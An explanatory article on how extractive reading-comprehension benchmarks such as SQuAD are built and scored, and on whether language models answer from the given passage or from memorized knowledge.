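# Extractive reading-comprehension benchmarks: do models answer from the passage or from memory?

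## How a span-extraction reading test is built

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a set of texts and questions for measuring how well a computer system answers questions about a text it is given. In an extractive benchmark, the system answers by picking out words from the text. The best-known example is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016. Many other datasets now share its format, and developers have long used SQuAD to compare new language models with old ones.

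A high score doesn't necessarily show that the system has read the text. A system can also find the right words because they are next to words from the question, because it learned the fact somewhere else, or because it has seen the same question before. Which of these explains the score depends a good deal on how people wrote the questions and how the system produces its answers.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) begins with a short text about precipitation, called the passage or context. The passage defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity", lists its main forms, and describes how droplets merge. The first question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". Two further questions on the same passage have the answers "graupel" and "within a cloud". Each answer is a span, a run of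 one or more consecutive words in the passage. A reader is any system that takes a passage and a question and returns an answer, however it works.

Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that a reader can reach the answer "gravity" by first finding the part of the passage about falling and then working out that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place.

### Collecting the questions

To get passages of decent quality, the Stanford team ranked the articles of English Wikipedia by PageRank, a measure of how many other pages link to a page and how well linked those pages are. They drew 536 articles at random from the top 10,000. They then removed images, figures and tables and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs, each used as one passage.

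These are short texts. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, converted SQuAD and 17 other datasets to a single format for a competition, and counted an average of 137 tokens in a SQuAD passage and 11 in a question. (A token is a word, a punctuation mark or sometimes a piece of a word.)

Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions. They earned $9 an hour and spent about four minutes on each paragraph, typing up to five questions and highlighting the answer to each in the text. The instructions asked for hard questions in the worker's own words, and the team disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. The workers produced 107,785 question-answer pairs.

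The team then randomly assigned 80% of the articles to a training set, 10% to a development set that researchers can use to check their work, and 10% to a test set that Stanford kept hidden. Because the team kept each article whole, no model is tested on paragraphs from an article it trained on. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper on SQuAD's second version, lists 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions for version 1.1, a total of 83 fewer than the published figure.

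The team collected at least two extra answers for each development and test question. New crowdworkers saw the paragraph and the question, but not the first answer, and selected the shortest span that answered the question. The extra answers make the scoring less dependent on one person's judgment and give a rough idea of how well people do. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one new worker found no answer in the paragraph.

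Most importantly, the person who wrote the question was looking at the answer. *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey by Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), calls such questions "probing", because the writer already knows the answer and wants to test someone, and contrasts them with "information-seeking" questions, such as those people type into a search engine. A probing question tends to follow the passage closely, even when the writer has been told to rephrase. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid this in *NewsQA*, a dataset built on CNN news stories, by showing question writers only the headline and summary of a story. A second group of workers then looked for the answers in the full text, and some questions turned out to have no answer there. In SQuAD 1.1, by contrast, a reader can assume that the answer is somewhere in the passage, an assumption that SQuAD 2.0 later removed.

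Dates and other numbers make up 19.8% of the answers to the crowdworkers' questions in the development set. Names of people, places and other things account for 32.6%, and common noun phrases such as "property damage" for 31.8%. The remaining 15.8% are adjective phrases, verb phrases, clauses and other answers. The range is wider than in most earlier large tests, where the answer was always a single word or name.

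To see what answering the questions requires, Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of them by hand, four from each of the 48 development articles. They found syntactic variation in 64.1%, meaning that the question, even when turned into a statement, has a different grammatical structure from the sentence with the answer. In 33.3%, the question uses a synonym, such as "called" where the passage has "referred to". In 9.1%, matching the wording requires world knowledge, for instance that the European Parliament is a governing body. Only 13.6% require the reader to combine several sentences, and 6.1% are ambiguous or have an answer that the team disputed. The figures add up to more than 100% because a question can have more than one label.

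Trischler and colleagues labelled 1,000 SQuAD questions on a different scheme and were less impressed. They classed 39.8% as word matching, where the important words of the question appear right around the answer, so a keyword search could do well. Another 34.3% paraphrase a single sentence, and 20.5% require inference or combining sentences. The team was promoting a competing dataset, but the two counts do not really conflict, because a question can differ in grammar from its sentence and still share all of its important words. In both counts, the answer usually depends on one sentence of the passage.

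The span format is one of several, which can be compared using an example sentence from Rogers and colleagues, "Einstein was born in 1879". In a span test, the system must answer "When was Einstein born?" with the word "1879" from the text. In a fill-in-the-blank test, also called a cloze test, the system must restore the hidden year. In a multiple-choice test, it must choose between 1879 and 1880. In an open-domain test, it gets no passage and must find the answer in a large collection of documents, such as the whole of Wikipedia.

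Span-extraction tests take little work to build, since people only have to write the questions and mark the answers, and they are easy to grade because the possible correct answers are limited. But each answer must appear word for word in the passage. Rogers and colleagues point out that the format therefore has little room for questions about what an author intended or what the text implies without stating. A perfect score on SQuAD would cover only part of what people ordinarily mean by reading comprehension.

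### Span readers

A passage of 137 tokens contains 9,453 possible spans (137 × 138 / 2). To reduce the number of candidates, Rajpurkar and colleagues' statistical baseline, the first SQuAD model, considered only spans that a parser marked as phrases. This excluded the correct answer for more than a fifth of the development questions.

*Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) compared two designs that pick positions in the passage. The "sequence" model picks the words of the answer one at a time, which need not be adjacent. The "boundary" model picks only the first and last words, and the answer is the text from one to the other. With the same number of parameters, the boundary model gave exactly the reference answer on 61.1% of development questions, compared with 54.4% for the sequence model. Well-known reading models that followed also pick the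 start and end of the answer.

BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, is a good case to work through, because its span-picking part is so small. For each token *i* of the passage, BERT computes a list of numbers, the vector Tᵢ, which depends on that token and on everything around it, the question included. To turn BERT into a span reader, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, add just two more vectors, S for start and E for end. The start score of token *i* is the product S·Tᵢ, and the end score of token *j* is E·Tⱼ. The score of the span from *i* to *j* is the sum

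S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, where *j* must not come before *i*.

The reader returns the legal span with the highest sum. Here is how that might go for the question about falling precipitation, with invented scores for five consecutive words of the passage:

| Word | Start score | End score |
|---|---|---|
| vapor | 1 | 5 |
| that | 0 | 0 |
| falls | 1 | 0 |
| under | 3 | 1 |
| gravity | 4 | 4 |

"Gravity" has the highest start score and "vapor" has the highest end score. Their sum is 9, but the span is not legal because it would end before it begins. Among the legal spans, "gravity" alone scores 4 + 4 = 8, "under gravity" scores 3 + 4 = 7, and "vapor" alone scores 1 + 5 = 6, so the reader answers "gravity". If the start score of "under" were 5, the reader would answer "under gravity", and an exact-match score would count that as a miss.

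The scores can also be expressed as probabilities. The probability that the answer starts at token *i* is exp(S·Tᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(S·Tⱼ) over all tokens *j* in the passage, and the end probability is calculated the same way from the end scores. Over the five words above, "gravity" has a start probability of about 0.67 and an end probability of about 0.26. Multiplying the two probabilities ranks the spans in the same order as adding the scores. Training adjusts the model to minimize −log P(start) − log P(end) for the known correct start and end. Some models also limit the length of the answer. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017), the last word of an answer can come at most 15 tokens after the first.

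A span reader can only return words from the passage, so anything it has learned elsewhere can only raise or lower the scores of those words. The same score can also arise for different reasons. "Gravity" may get its 4 because the model has worked out the role of "under", or because "falls" is nearby and the question contains "fall". The Stanford baseline was built to use clues of the second kind, such as counts of shared words and grammatical paths between them, and it found the right sentence 79.3% of the time. Its main difficulty was finding the exact words within the sentence.

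### Generative readers

A generative language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, writes its answer one token at a time rather than assigning start and end scores. Each token can be any in its vocabulary. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes training such a model to make each token of the reference answer as probable as possible, given the passage, the question and the answer tokens so far. Large models are often tested with a written prompt, without this training.

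*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes a sample prompt with a passage titled "The Blitz" about German air raids in March 1941. The prompt then gives one question with its answer and a second, about when the Luftwaffe flew inland missions, with the answer left blank. The model is supposed to fill in "only on moonlit nights", a phrase from the passage. The first question shows the model what an answer should look like. Other prompts give explicit instructions, such as one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that begins, "Answer each question using information in the preceding background paragraph."

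*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) instructs chat models to give the shortest possible answer, copied exactly from the text, and one of its prompts adds, "Please, do not rely on your personal background knowledge". A span reader doesn't need the instruction to copy because it can only select text from the passage, but a generative model can use words from anywhere and may not follow the prompt.

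*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the models' architecture, which has no explicit way to refer to a part of the input. It groups the workarounds into three families: the model copies out the whole text with tags around the span, gives the span's position as numbers, or writes the words of the span, which are then searched for in the text. The last method fails when the model copies inaccurately, and *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) notes that the text may then contain no match. SQuAD's scoring compares the words of the answer and not their position, so a model can take the test without giving the answer's location in the passage.

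Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer worded differently from the references. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, discuss a question whose reference answers are three versions of "a round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that answered "visiting every site in Milan" would be right but would not match. They gave 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0 to two commercial models, using a prompt and no special training. On the 4,990 questions that have an answer, Claude Opus 4.6 matched a reference exactly 78.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.6%. In 888 of its 1,053 misses, Claude gave an answer that differed from the references rather than refusing. Another language model checked those 888 answers against the passage and accepted 95.3% of them. Although this is one model's assessment of another, it suggests that wording accounts for many of the misses.

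In the same experiment, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, matched the reference answer on 64.8% of the answerable questions when only prompted, and on 93.8% after one round of training on 87,000 SQuAD examples. Much of what it learned was probably where crowdworkers tend to begin and end an answer, since the training is unlikely to have made it a better reader than Claude Opus 4.6.

When both are trained, neither generative nor span-extraction readers always score higher. Luo and colleagues built both types from the same underlying models and tested them on six datasets of the kind they had trained on. With Google's T5, the generative version averaged an F1 of 81.0 and the span version 79.1 (F1 gives credit for partial overlap with the reference answer). With BART, the span version averaged 77.3 and the generative version 70.2.

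### Pretraining and parametric knowledge

The first SQuAD readers had almost no source of answers other than the passage and the training questions. Wang and Jiang's reader started with ready-made word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and learned the rest from SQuAD. Its smaller version had 882,000 parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Such a reader could learn that "when" calls for a date, but it had little chance to learn when anyone was born, except for people in the training articles, and the test used other articles.

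Before training BERT on SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues pretrained it, which means they first trained it on a very large body of text with no particular task in view. The text came from a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words). They selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the original tokens from the surrounding text.

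Grammar and context help a model predict hidden words, but so does knowing facts. A model completing "Dante was born in" does better if its parameters somehow hold the name of the city. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested BERT and other pretrained models on blanks like this and recovered a surprising amount of factual knowledge. Facts that a model learned in training and can produce without being shown them again are usually called parametric knowledge.

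Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, trained versions of T5 to answer trivia questions with no text to consult, which they compare to a closed-book exam. The version with 220 million parameters got 29.1% right on the TriviaQA test set, and the version with 11 billion got 50.1%. Extra pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the larger model's score to 60.5%. BERT in its usual span-extraction form cannot take this test, because it selects its answers from a passage, but it may still have facts stored in its parameters.

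Scores on SQuAD rose steeply over the same period. On the development set, the Stanford baseline had an F1 of 51.0, Wang and Jiang's best single model reached 73.9, and the large version of BERT reached 90.9. Remembered facts don't explain all of the last jump. Devlin and colleagues also pretrained a version of BERT on the same text, and so with the same facts available, that could use only the words to the left of each position. Its F1 was 77.8, against 87.9 for an otherwise matching version that used the words on both sides. Adding a layer that reads in both directions to the left-only version, and training that layer only on SQuAD, recovered seven of those ten points. So a good part of BERT's advantage on SQuAD comes from better modeling of how the words in a passage relate to one another. These figures don't show how much of the rest comes from memory.

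A model could still answer from memory, and SQuAD's choice of material makes this more likely. Its passages come from the most heavily linked articles of English Wikipedia, which BERT's pretraining covered, so BERT had very likely already trained on most of the articles behind the test, though not on the questions. Some questions also test common knowledge. Most schoolchildren can answer "What causes precipitation to fall?" without a passage. A generative model that has learned this fact can write "gravity", while a span reader that has learned it only needs to find the word in the passage. The question with the answer "graupel" is a fairer test because it asks which form of precipitation is missing from a list, and the full list is in the passage.

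Some earlier tests were designed to prevent models from answering from memory. MCTest, a multiple-choice test from 2013, used children's stories invented by crowdworkers, so the answers could come only from the text. A large news test from 2015 replaced the names in its articles with arbitrary labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues took no such precaution with SQuAD, but they had little reason to in 2016, when models learned nearly everything from SQuAD itself.

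## How answers are scored and compared with people

SQuAD has two scores, exact match (EM) and F1. EM is the percentage of questions for which the given answer is identical to a reference answer, a span marked by a crowdworker. F1 also gives credit for partial matches. Before comparing answers, the official scoring script converts them to lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so "The Normans." and "normans" count as the same answer.

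F1 depends on two fractions. Precision is the fraction of the reader's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the fraction of the reference's words that also appear in the reader's answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This works out to twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two answers.

Suppose the reference is "John Elway" and a reader answers "quarterback John Elway". Two of the reader's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the reference are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.8, while EM is 0.

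Each test question has at least three reference answers. The script compares the reader's answer with all of them and keeps the best result, so if another crowdworker had marked "quarterback John Elway", the same answer would get full marks on both scores. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, give the general formulas. For a set S of questions, where f(p, q) is the reader's answer to question q about passage p and a¹, ..., aⁿ are the references:

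EM = (1/|S|) Σ maxᵢ 1[f(p, q) = aⁱ]

F1 = (1/|S|) Σ maxᵢ v(aⁱ, f(p, q))

Here 1[...] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and v is the F1 of a single pair of answers. Researchers usually multiply both results by 100.

F1 ignores word order and gives every word the same weight. If the reference answer is "30 April", the wrong answer "29 April" gets half credit. A correct answer gets no credit if it shares no words with the reference.

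### The human scores

To measure human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each question as the human's and used the others as references. On the test set, this gave an EM of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8. Most of the 23% of answers that did not exactly match a reference differed in how much they included, so they were not necessarily wrong. For example, "monsoon trough" scored against "movement of the monsoon trough" gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. On the development set, human F1 was 95.4 when the answer was a person's name and 82.4 when it was a verb phrase, where it is less obvious which words to leave out.

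Some disagreements lower the human score more than others. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". If the first worker's answer is used as the human answer, people score zero on that question. If either of the others is used, they get full marks. Small chance differences like this add up. Human F1 was 90.5 on the development set but 86.8 on the test set, even though the Stanford team's statistical baseline scored 51.0 on both.

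The method also gives models an advantage. When a question has three human answers, a model can match any of them, but the human answer being scored can match only the other two. If three workers mark three different spans, human EM is 0, while a model that picks any of the three gets 1.

Stanford's public leaderboard for SQuAD 1.1 lists the human scores that models later had to beat, 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1, which are higher than the first paper's. Both sets of scores use one person's answer per question, but the first paper used version 1.0 of the data. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention that Wang and Jiang's neural reader had similar scores on both versions, so the rise of more than four points probably reflects the collected answers more than how well people read.

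For SQuAD 2.0, the human scores are 86.9 EM and 89.5 F1. *Know What You Don't Know* obtained them by collecting an average of 4.8 new answers per question and taking a majority vote, so that one worker's unusual choice of span doesn't decide the result. EM is higher than on version 1.1 partly because of the voting and partly because about half of the questions in version 2.0 have no answer in the passage, and on those a reader gets either full marks or zero on both scores. For the same reasons, the 89.5 F1 is not comparable with the 91.2 F1 on version 1.1, which the paper considers a likely underestimate of human accuracy.

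The crowdworkers also weren't trying very hard. The suggested pace was five questions in two minutes, for about six cents a question, and they got no feedback on what a typical SQuAD answer looks like. The graduate students and postdocs among Miller and colleagues first practiced on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the references, and then scored an F1 of 95.1 on about 1,000 questions from the development set. Some of the improvement presumably came from taking more care, and some from knowing where SQuAD answers tend to start and stop, which models also learn in training.

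### How models passed the human scores

The statistical baseline had an EM of 40.4. Neural readers soon did much better, as these entries from Stanford's leaderboard for version 1.1 show. An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained models into one answer.

| Date of entry | Reader | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| | One crowdworker per question | 82.30 | 91.22 |
| August 2016 | Wang and Jiang's boundary model | 60.47 | 70.70 |
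| November 2016 | BiDAF (Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington) | 67.97 | 77.32 |
| October 2017 | r-net (Microsoft) | 76.46 | 84.27 |
| January 3, 2018 | r-net+, ensemble (Microsoft) | 82.65 | 88.49 |
| January 5, 2018 | SLQA+, ensemble (Alibaba) | 82.44 | 88.61 |
| September 26, 2018 | nlnet, ensemble (Microsoft) | 85.95 | 91.68 |
| October 5, 2018 | BERT, single model (Google) | 85.08 | 91.84 |
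| October 5, 2018 | BERT, ensemble (Google) | 87.43 | 93.16 |

The two entries from January 2018 made the news. In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, the company's chief scientist for language processing, Luo Si, called the result "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". A Bloomberg story with the same headline as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) said the model had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset rather than the test.

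On the test's 9,533 questions, the percentages correspond to 7,846 exact matches for the crowdworkers, 7,859 for Alibaba and 7,879 for Microsoft. Alibaba therefore beat the crowdworkers by 13 questions and Microsoft beat them by 33, but on F1 the two companies trailed by 2.6 and 2.7 points, respectively.

The two scores together also give some idea of what the misses were like. Each exact match adds a full point to F1, so the rest of the F1 total comes from the other questions. On those questions, average F1 was about 0.50 for the human answers, 0.35 for the Alibaba model and 0.34 for the Microsoft model. When the models missed, they were more likely than people to have chosen the wrong part of the passage, rather than to have included a few words too many or too few.

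Both January 2018 entries were also ensembles, or groups of models. The single models that the same two teams submitted that month had EMs of 80.4 and 79.9, below the human score. The ensembles beat the human score by a fraction of a percentage point on EM, the stricter of the two scores, and that human score came from one hurried worker per question.

That description was out of date by the fall. Microsoft's nlnet ensemble passed the human F1 in late September, and nine days later a single BERT model was ahead of people on both EM and F1. On SQuAD 2.0, where the human scores came from a vote, an ensemble based on BERT passed them on March 20, 2019. It scored 87.1 EM and 89.47 F1, against the leaderboard's 86.8 and 89.45 for people. In May 2019 XLNet, another pretrained model, reached an F1 of 95.1 on version 1.1, the same figure that Miller and colleagues later reported for people.

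Full Fact concluded in January 2018 that computers were not getting better than people at reading, partly because the exact answer to a SQuAD question is always in the paragraph. One of SQuAD's creators had said that even elementary school comprehension tests are harder. Full Fact also quoted the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who said the purpose of the human evaluation was "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". This is a little too generous to the Stanford team, because Rajpurkar and colleagues presented 86.8 as "human performance" and measured how much remained to be done by the distance to it. Companies that announced they had closed the gap were following the paper's framing, but it was a mistake to describe a score on short Wikipedia paragraphs as reading in general.

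### New questions and other kinds of text

By 2020, researchers had been working on SQuAD for almost four years. Each time they kept a change because it raised the score, they risked fitting their models to the peculiarities of one set of questions, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. To check for this, Miller and colleagues built a new test set the same way. They drew 48 new articles from the original list of 10,000, used the text as it stood around June 2016, and gave crowdworkers the same instructions and pay, adjusted for inflation. They then ran more than 100 models from the leaderboard on the 7,938 new questions.

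On the new test, the models' average F1 was only 1.5 points lower than on the original, and 95% of the models were within 2.7 points of their old score. XLNet dropped by 2.7 points, but so did the human F1, so the new questions are probably slightly harder. Each additional point on the old test went with about 0.92 of a point on the new one, whereas the later gains should have faded on new questions if repeated use of the test had inflated the scores.

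This is good evidence that the models had not simply adapted to the old test questions. It's weaker evidence that they answered from the passage, because the new passages also come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining data.

Miller and colleagues also collected questions on New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They used the same procedure and matched passage lengths to SQuAD's so that the main difference would be the kind of text.

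| Source of the passages | Average drop in F1, models | Drop in F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

BERT's score fell by only about 2.1 points on the New York Times passages, which were not part of its pretraining text, so it evidently did not need to have trained on an article to answer questions about it. It may still have known some of the facts, since newspapers and Wikipedia cover many of the same people and events.

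The Reddit and Amazon results are harder to reconcile with the idea that these models read as people do. Better models lost less, with BERT dropping by 11.9 points on Amazon and a version of BiDAF by 21.0, but even BERT lost about four times as much as the human readers. Miller and colleagues looked for an explanation in the types of answers, the grammatical distance between question and passage, the reasoning required and the length of the passages. None of these explained much of the drop. On Reddit, for example, the different mix of answer types would account for only two or three points of the 14-point drop. Training on five more datasets helped one model, Delphi, to beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, but it remained well below people. Many other models gained little robustness from extra training data.

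XLNet's odd result on the New York Times passages shows why it helps to look at both scores. The model lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of EM. It was apparently still finding most of the answers but marking the wrong start or end, since a model that had stopped finding them would have lost far more F1. Miller and colleagues could not trace the problem to unusual characters in the text.

### Scoring generative models

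A span reader trained on SQuAD learns to give short answers, whereas a chat model tends to reply in sentences, and every extra word lowers its precision. If the reference has two words and a correct 26-word reply includes both, the reply's F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 26), or 0.14.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The paper is about storing passages in a model's parameters, but for comparison it also tests Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with the passages and questions in the prompt. The model's F1 on SQuAD was 71.1 when it was instructed to output only the answer and 22.6 without that instruction.

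The model did not become worse at finding answers. Its recall was 89.6 with the instruction and 93.9 without it, so nearly all the words of the reference answers were in its replies either way. Precision fell from 67.4 to 14.2. (The script calculates F1 for each question before averaging, so the reported F1 is not the harmonic mean of these two averages.)

Without this context, a score of 71.1 would seem to put the model level with Wang and Jiang's reader from August 2016. A score of 22.6 would seem to put it just above a baseline that looks for words shared by the question and the passage, which had an F1 of about 20 in the first SQuAD paper. Zhong and colleagues rightly treat the lower score as mostly a measure of answer length and format. Using recall instead would not solve the problem, because a model could get perfect recall by repeating the whole passage.

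Other automatic scores also have problems. In *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs*, Abdelghaffar, Alansary and Hamdi (2026) trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on SQuAD 1.1. It scored 86.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words in common; 28.2 on BLEU, which counts matching runs of words and is a poor fit for answers of two or three words; and 95.4 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. But a tiny version of BERT with no training on the task scored 61.4 on BERTScore and 1.1 on ROUGE-L, so answers that are almost all wrong can still get a respectable BERTScore.

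A more promising approach is to ask another language model whether the answer is right. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested this on Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which normally use EM and F1, but not on SQuAD. Eight open models answered the questions, and two members of the team marked 1,288 of the answers as correct or incorrect. The team then measured how well each scoring method correlated with these labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

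Exact match (EM) had a correlation of 0.22 with human judgments, and F1 had a correlation of 0.40 when answers with an F1 of at least 0.5 were counted as correct. The three models used as judges had correlations of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, with Qwen 2.5 72B the highest. These methods can give very different results. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1 on EM and 26.1 on F1, but the Qwen judge marked 84.6% of its answers correct.

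However, the figure for EM is probably too low. One of the eight models, Llama 3.1 70B, had no exact matches among the answers with human labels, yet its EM on the full Quoref sample was 61.0. A random selection of questions is unlikely to produce that difference, so the labelled answers seem to overrepresent cases where exact matching fails. Also, only one person labelled each answer. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

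The judges also have weaknesses. Qwen's correlation with the human labels was 0.90 for numbers but 0.35 for occupations, on a sample of 72 answers. When asked what profession two people shared, one model listed screenwriter, director, producer and singer along with the reference answer, "actor". The judge accepted the list, but the human did not. Ho and colleagues found little sign that judges favor their own answers. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B. In 5.8% of the cases without an exact match, it accepted its own answer when all six other judges rejected it.

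Leaving the passage out of the judge's prompt raised Qwen's correlation from 0.85 to 0.91. The judge then only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing, which treats differences in wording more fairly than EM or F1 does. But an answer would still get the same mark whether the model remembered it or found it in the passage.

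## What it means to answer from the passage

The passage on precipitation contains the words "falls under gravity", and the first question asks what causes precipitation to fall. A model could reach the right answer in at least four ways.

A reader can answer by understanding the sentence, working out that precipitation is what falls and that "under" introduces a cause, and then returning that cause.

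A model can also answer by matching words. "Fall" in the question resembles "falls" in the passage, "What causes" usually calls for a noun, and "gravity" is a noun two words from "falls". "Vapor" is just as close on the other side, so the model also needs a preference for nouns that follow the verb. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) describes another such SQuAD question, which asks where the author of a book on Machiavelli was born. A careful person links the author to Leo Strauss, and Strauss to the pronoun in "He was born in Germany". A model that has learned only that "where" calls for a place could compare the two places in the passage, Germany and the United States, and choose the one nearer to "born".

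Or the model may have learned in pretraining that gravity makes rain fall. It then has the answer before it gets the passage.

Finally, the model's training data may have included the test item itself. SQuAD's development questions and answers are public, and a model trained on them could answer "gravity" because it memorized the answer to this exact question. Unlike a model that knows why rain falls, it may fail when the question is reworded.

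The scoring script gives full marks for "gravity" in all four cases. As *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* points out, when a passage agrees with what a model already knows, a right answer could come from either source. Asking more questions doesn't solve this on its own. Ten thousand right answers make luck unlikely, but a route that works for one question may well work for most of the others, since crowdworkers wrote them all in the same way. A reader can also combine routes, matching words to find the sentence, for instance, and using parametric knowledge to choose the word in it.

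### A definition in terms of other passages

The routes differ in what the reader would have answered if the passage had been different. Let f(p, q) be the answer that a reader gives to question q about passage p. Write p(a) for a passage that states the answer a, p(b) for the same passage altered to state b instead, and p(∅) for the same passage with no answer in it. The reader's answer depends on the passage if

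f(p(a), q) = a

f(p(b), q) = b

f(p(∅), q) = no answer

In the altered passages, precipitation might fall "under magnetism", or the sentence might stop at "falls". Here is what a reader that used only one route, and was free to write any answer, should do:

| Route | "falls under gravity" | "falls under magnetism" | "falls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the sentence | gravity | magnetism | no answer |
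| Matching words | gravity | magnetism | another nearby noun, or no answer |
| Recalling the fact | gravity | gravity | gravity |
| Recalling the test item | gravity | gravity | gravity |

A span reader can only answer with text from the passage, so it needs a more careful test. If "magnetism" replaces every "gravity" in the passage, the model can't answer "gravity" and may return "magnetism" only because no better span is left. For a fair test, the altered passage should still contain "gravity" somewhere else.

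*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) proposes tests along these lines, in which the same question is asked about several versions of a passage that describe slightly different situations. The definition resembles a condition for knowledge that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the condition is that a person knows something only if, had it been false, the method they used would not have led them to believe it. A lucky guess fails this condition because the guesser would have made the same guess even if it were wrong, and an answer from memory fails the definition above for much the same reason.

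A reader can depend on the passage without understanding it. The first two rows of the table are nearly the same because a reader that matches words also takes its answer from the passage and changes it when the passage changes. If that reader has learned to return nothing when no suitable noun is nearby, the rows are identical. The definition can therefore rule out answering from memory, but not answering from surface cues. To separate the first two rows, a test must change the passage's meaning while leaving the cues in place.

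An answer is evidence that a reader understood the passage only if the answer depends on the passage. But a reader may understand a passage and still reject what it says. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* therefore distinguishes understanding a text from being faithful to it, which means answering only from what the text contains. A model that answers "gravity" to a question about the magnetism passage has not been faithful to the passage, but it may still have understood it.

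### Four hard cases

Suppose a meteorologist takes the test. She reads the passage carefully and answers "gravity", which she already knew. If the passage had said "magnetism" instead, she might have assumed it was a mistake and still answered "gravity". By the definition, then, her answer did not depend on the passage, even though she read the word there.

Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces a result while another stands ready to produce it instead. Such cases are a problem for counterfactual theories, which explain causes by what would have happened otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis proposed a fairly radical revision of his 1973 theory in response to doubts about how it treated them. Nozick's example is a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would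 tell her he was fine and she would believe them. Nozick held the method fixed and asked what she would believe if he were ill and she still went by looking at him.

For the meteorologist, this means asking what she would have answered if she had gone by the passage. This gives the right verdict but is of little use to a tester, who wanted to find out which method she was using in the first place. It seems better to keep the stricter definition and accept that someone who did read the passage will sometimes get no credit. Testers can reduce the problem by telling people and models to answer only from the passage, or by choosing questions whose answers they can't already know.

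Other questions need outside knowledge to connect their wording to the passage. One in SQuAD asks which governing bodies have veto power, and the passage gives that power to the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union. A reader must already know that these are governing bodies. The definition rightly allows this use of memory, because the answer still depends on the passage. If the passage gave the veto to the European Commission instead, the answer would change. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) uses extractive question answering as its example of a "knowledge free" task. That description fits the paper's own task, which is to extract whole sentences, but it is too strong for SQuAD. The need for outside knowledge also limits how a tester can fairly alter a passage. If both bodies were replaced with invented names, a careful reader might abstain because nothing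 would identify them as governing bodies.

The definition also has to deal with misprints. If the passage had "falls under gravy", a sensible person would still answer "gravity", but SQuAD's reference answer would be "gravy", because the crowdworkers could only highlight words in the passage. Taken literally, the definition also requires "gravy". But a competent person would not conclude that the passage means rain falls under gravy, so b should be something that an author could have meant. Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction between plausible and implausible passages that contradict a model's answer from memory. If the model's answer is that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party.

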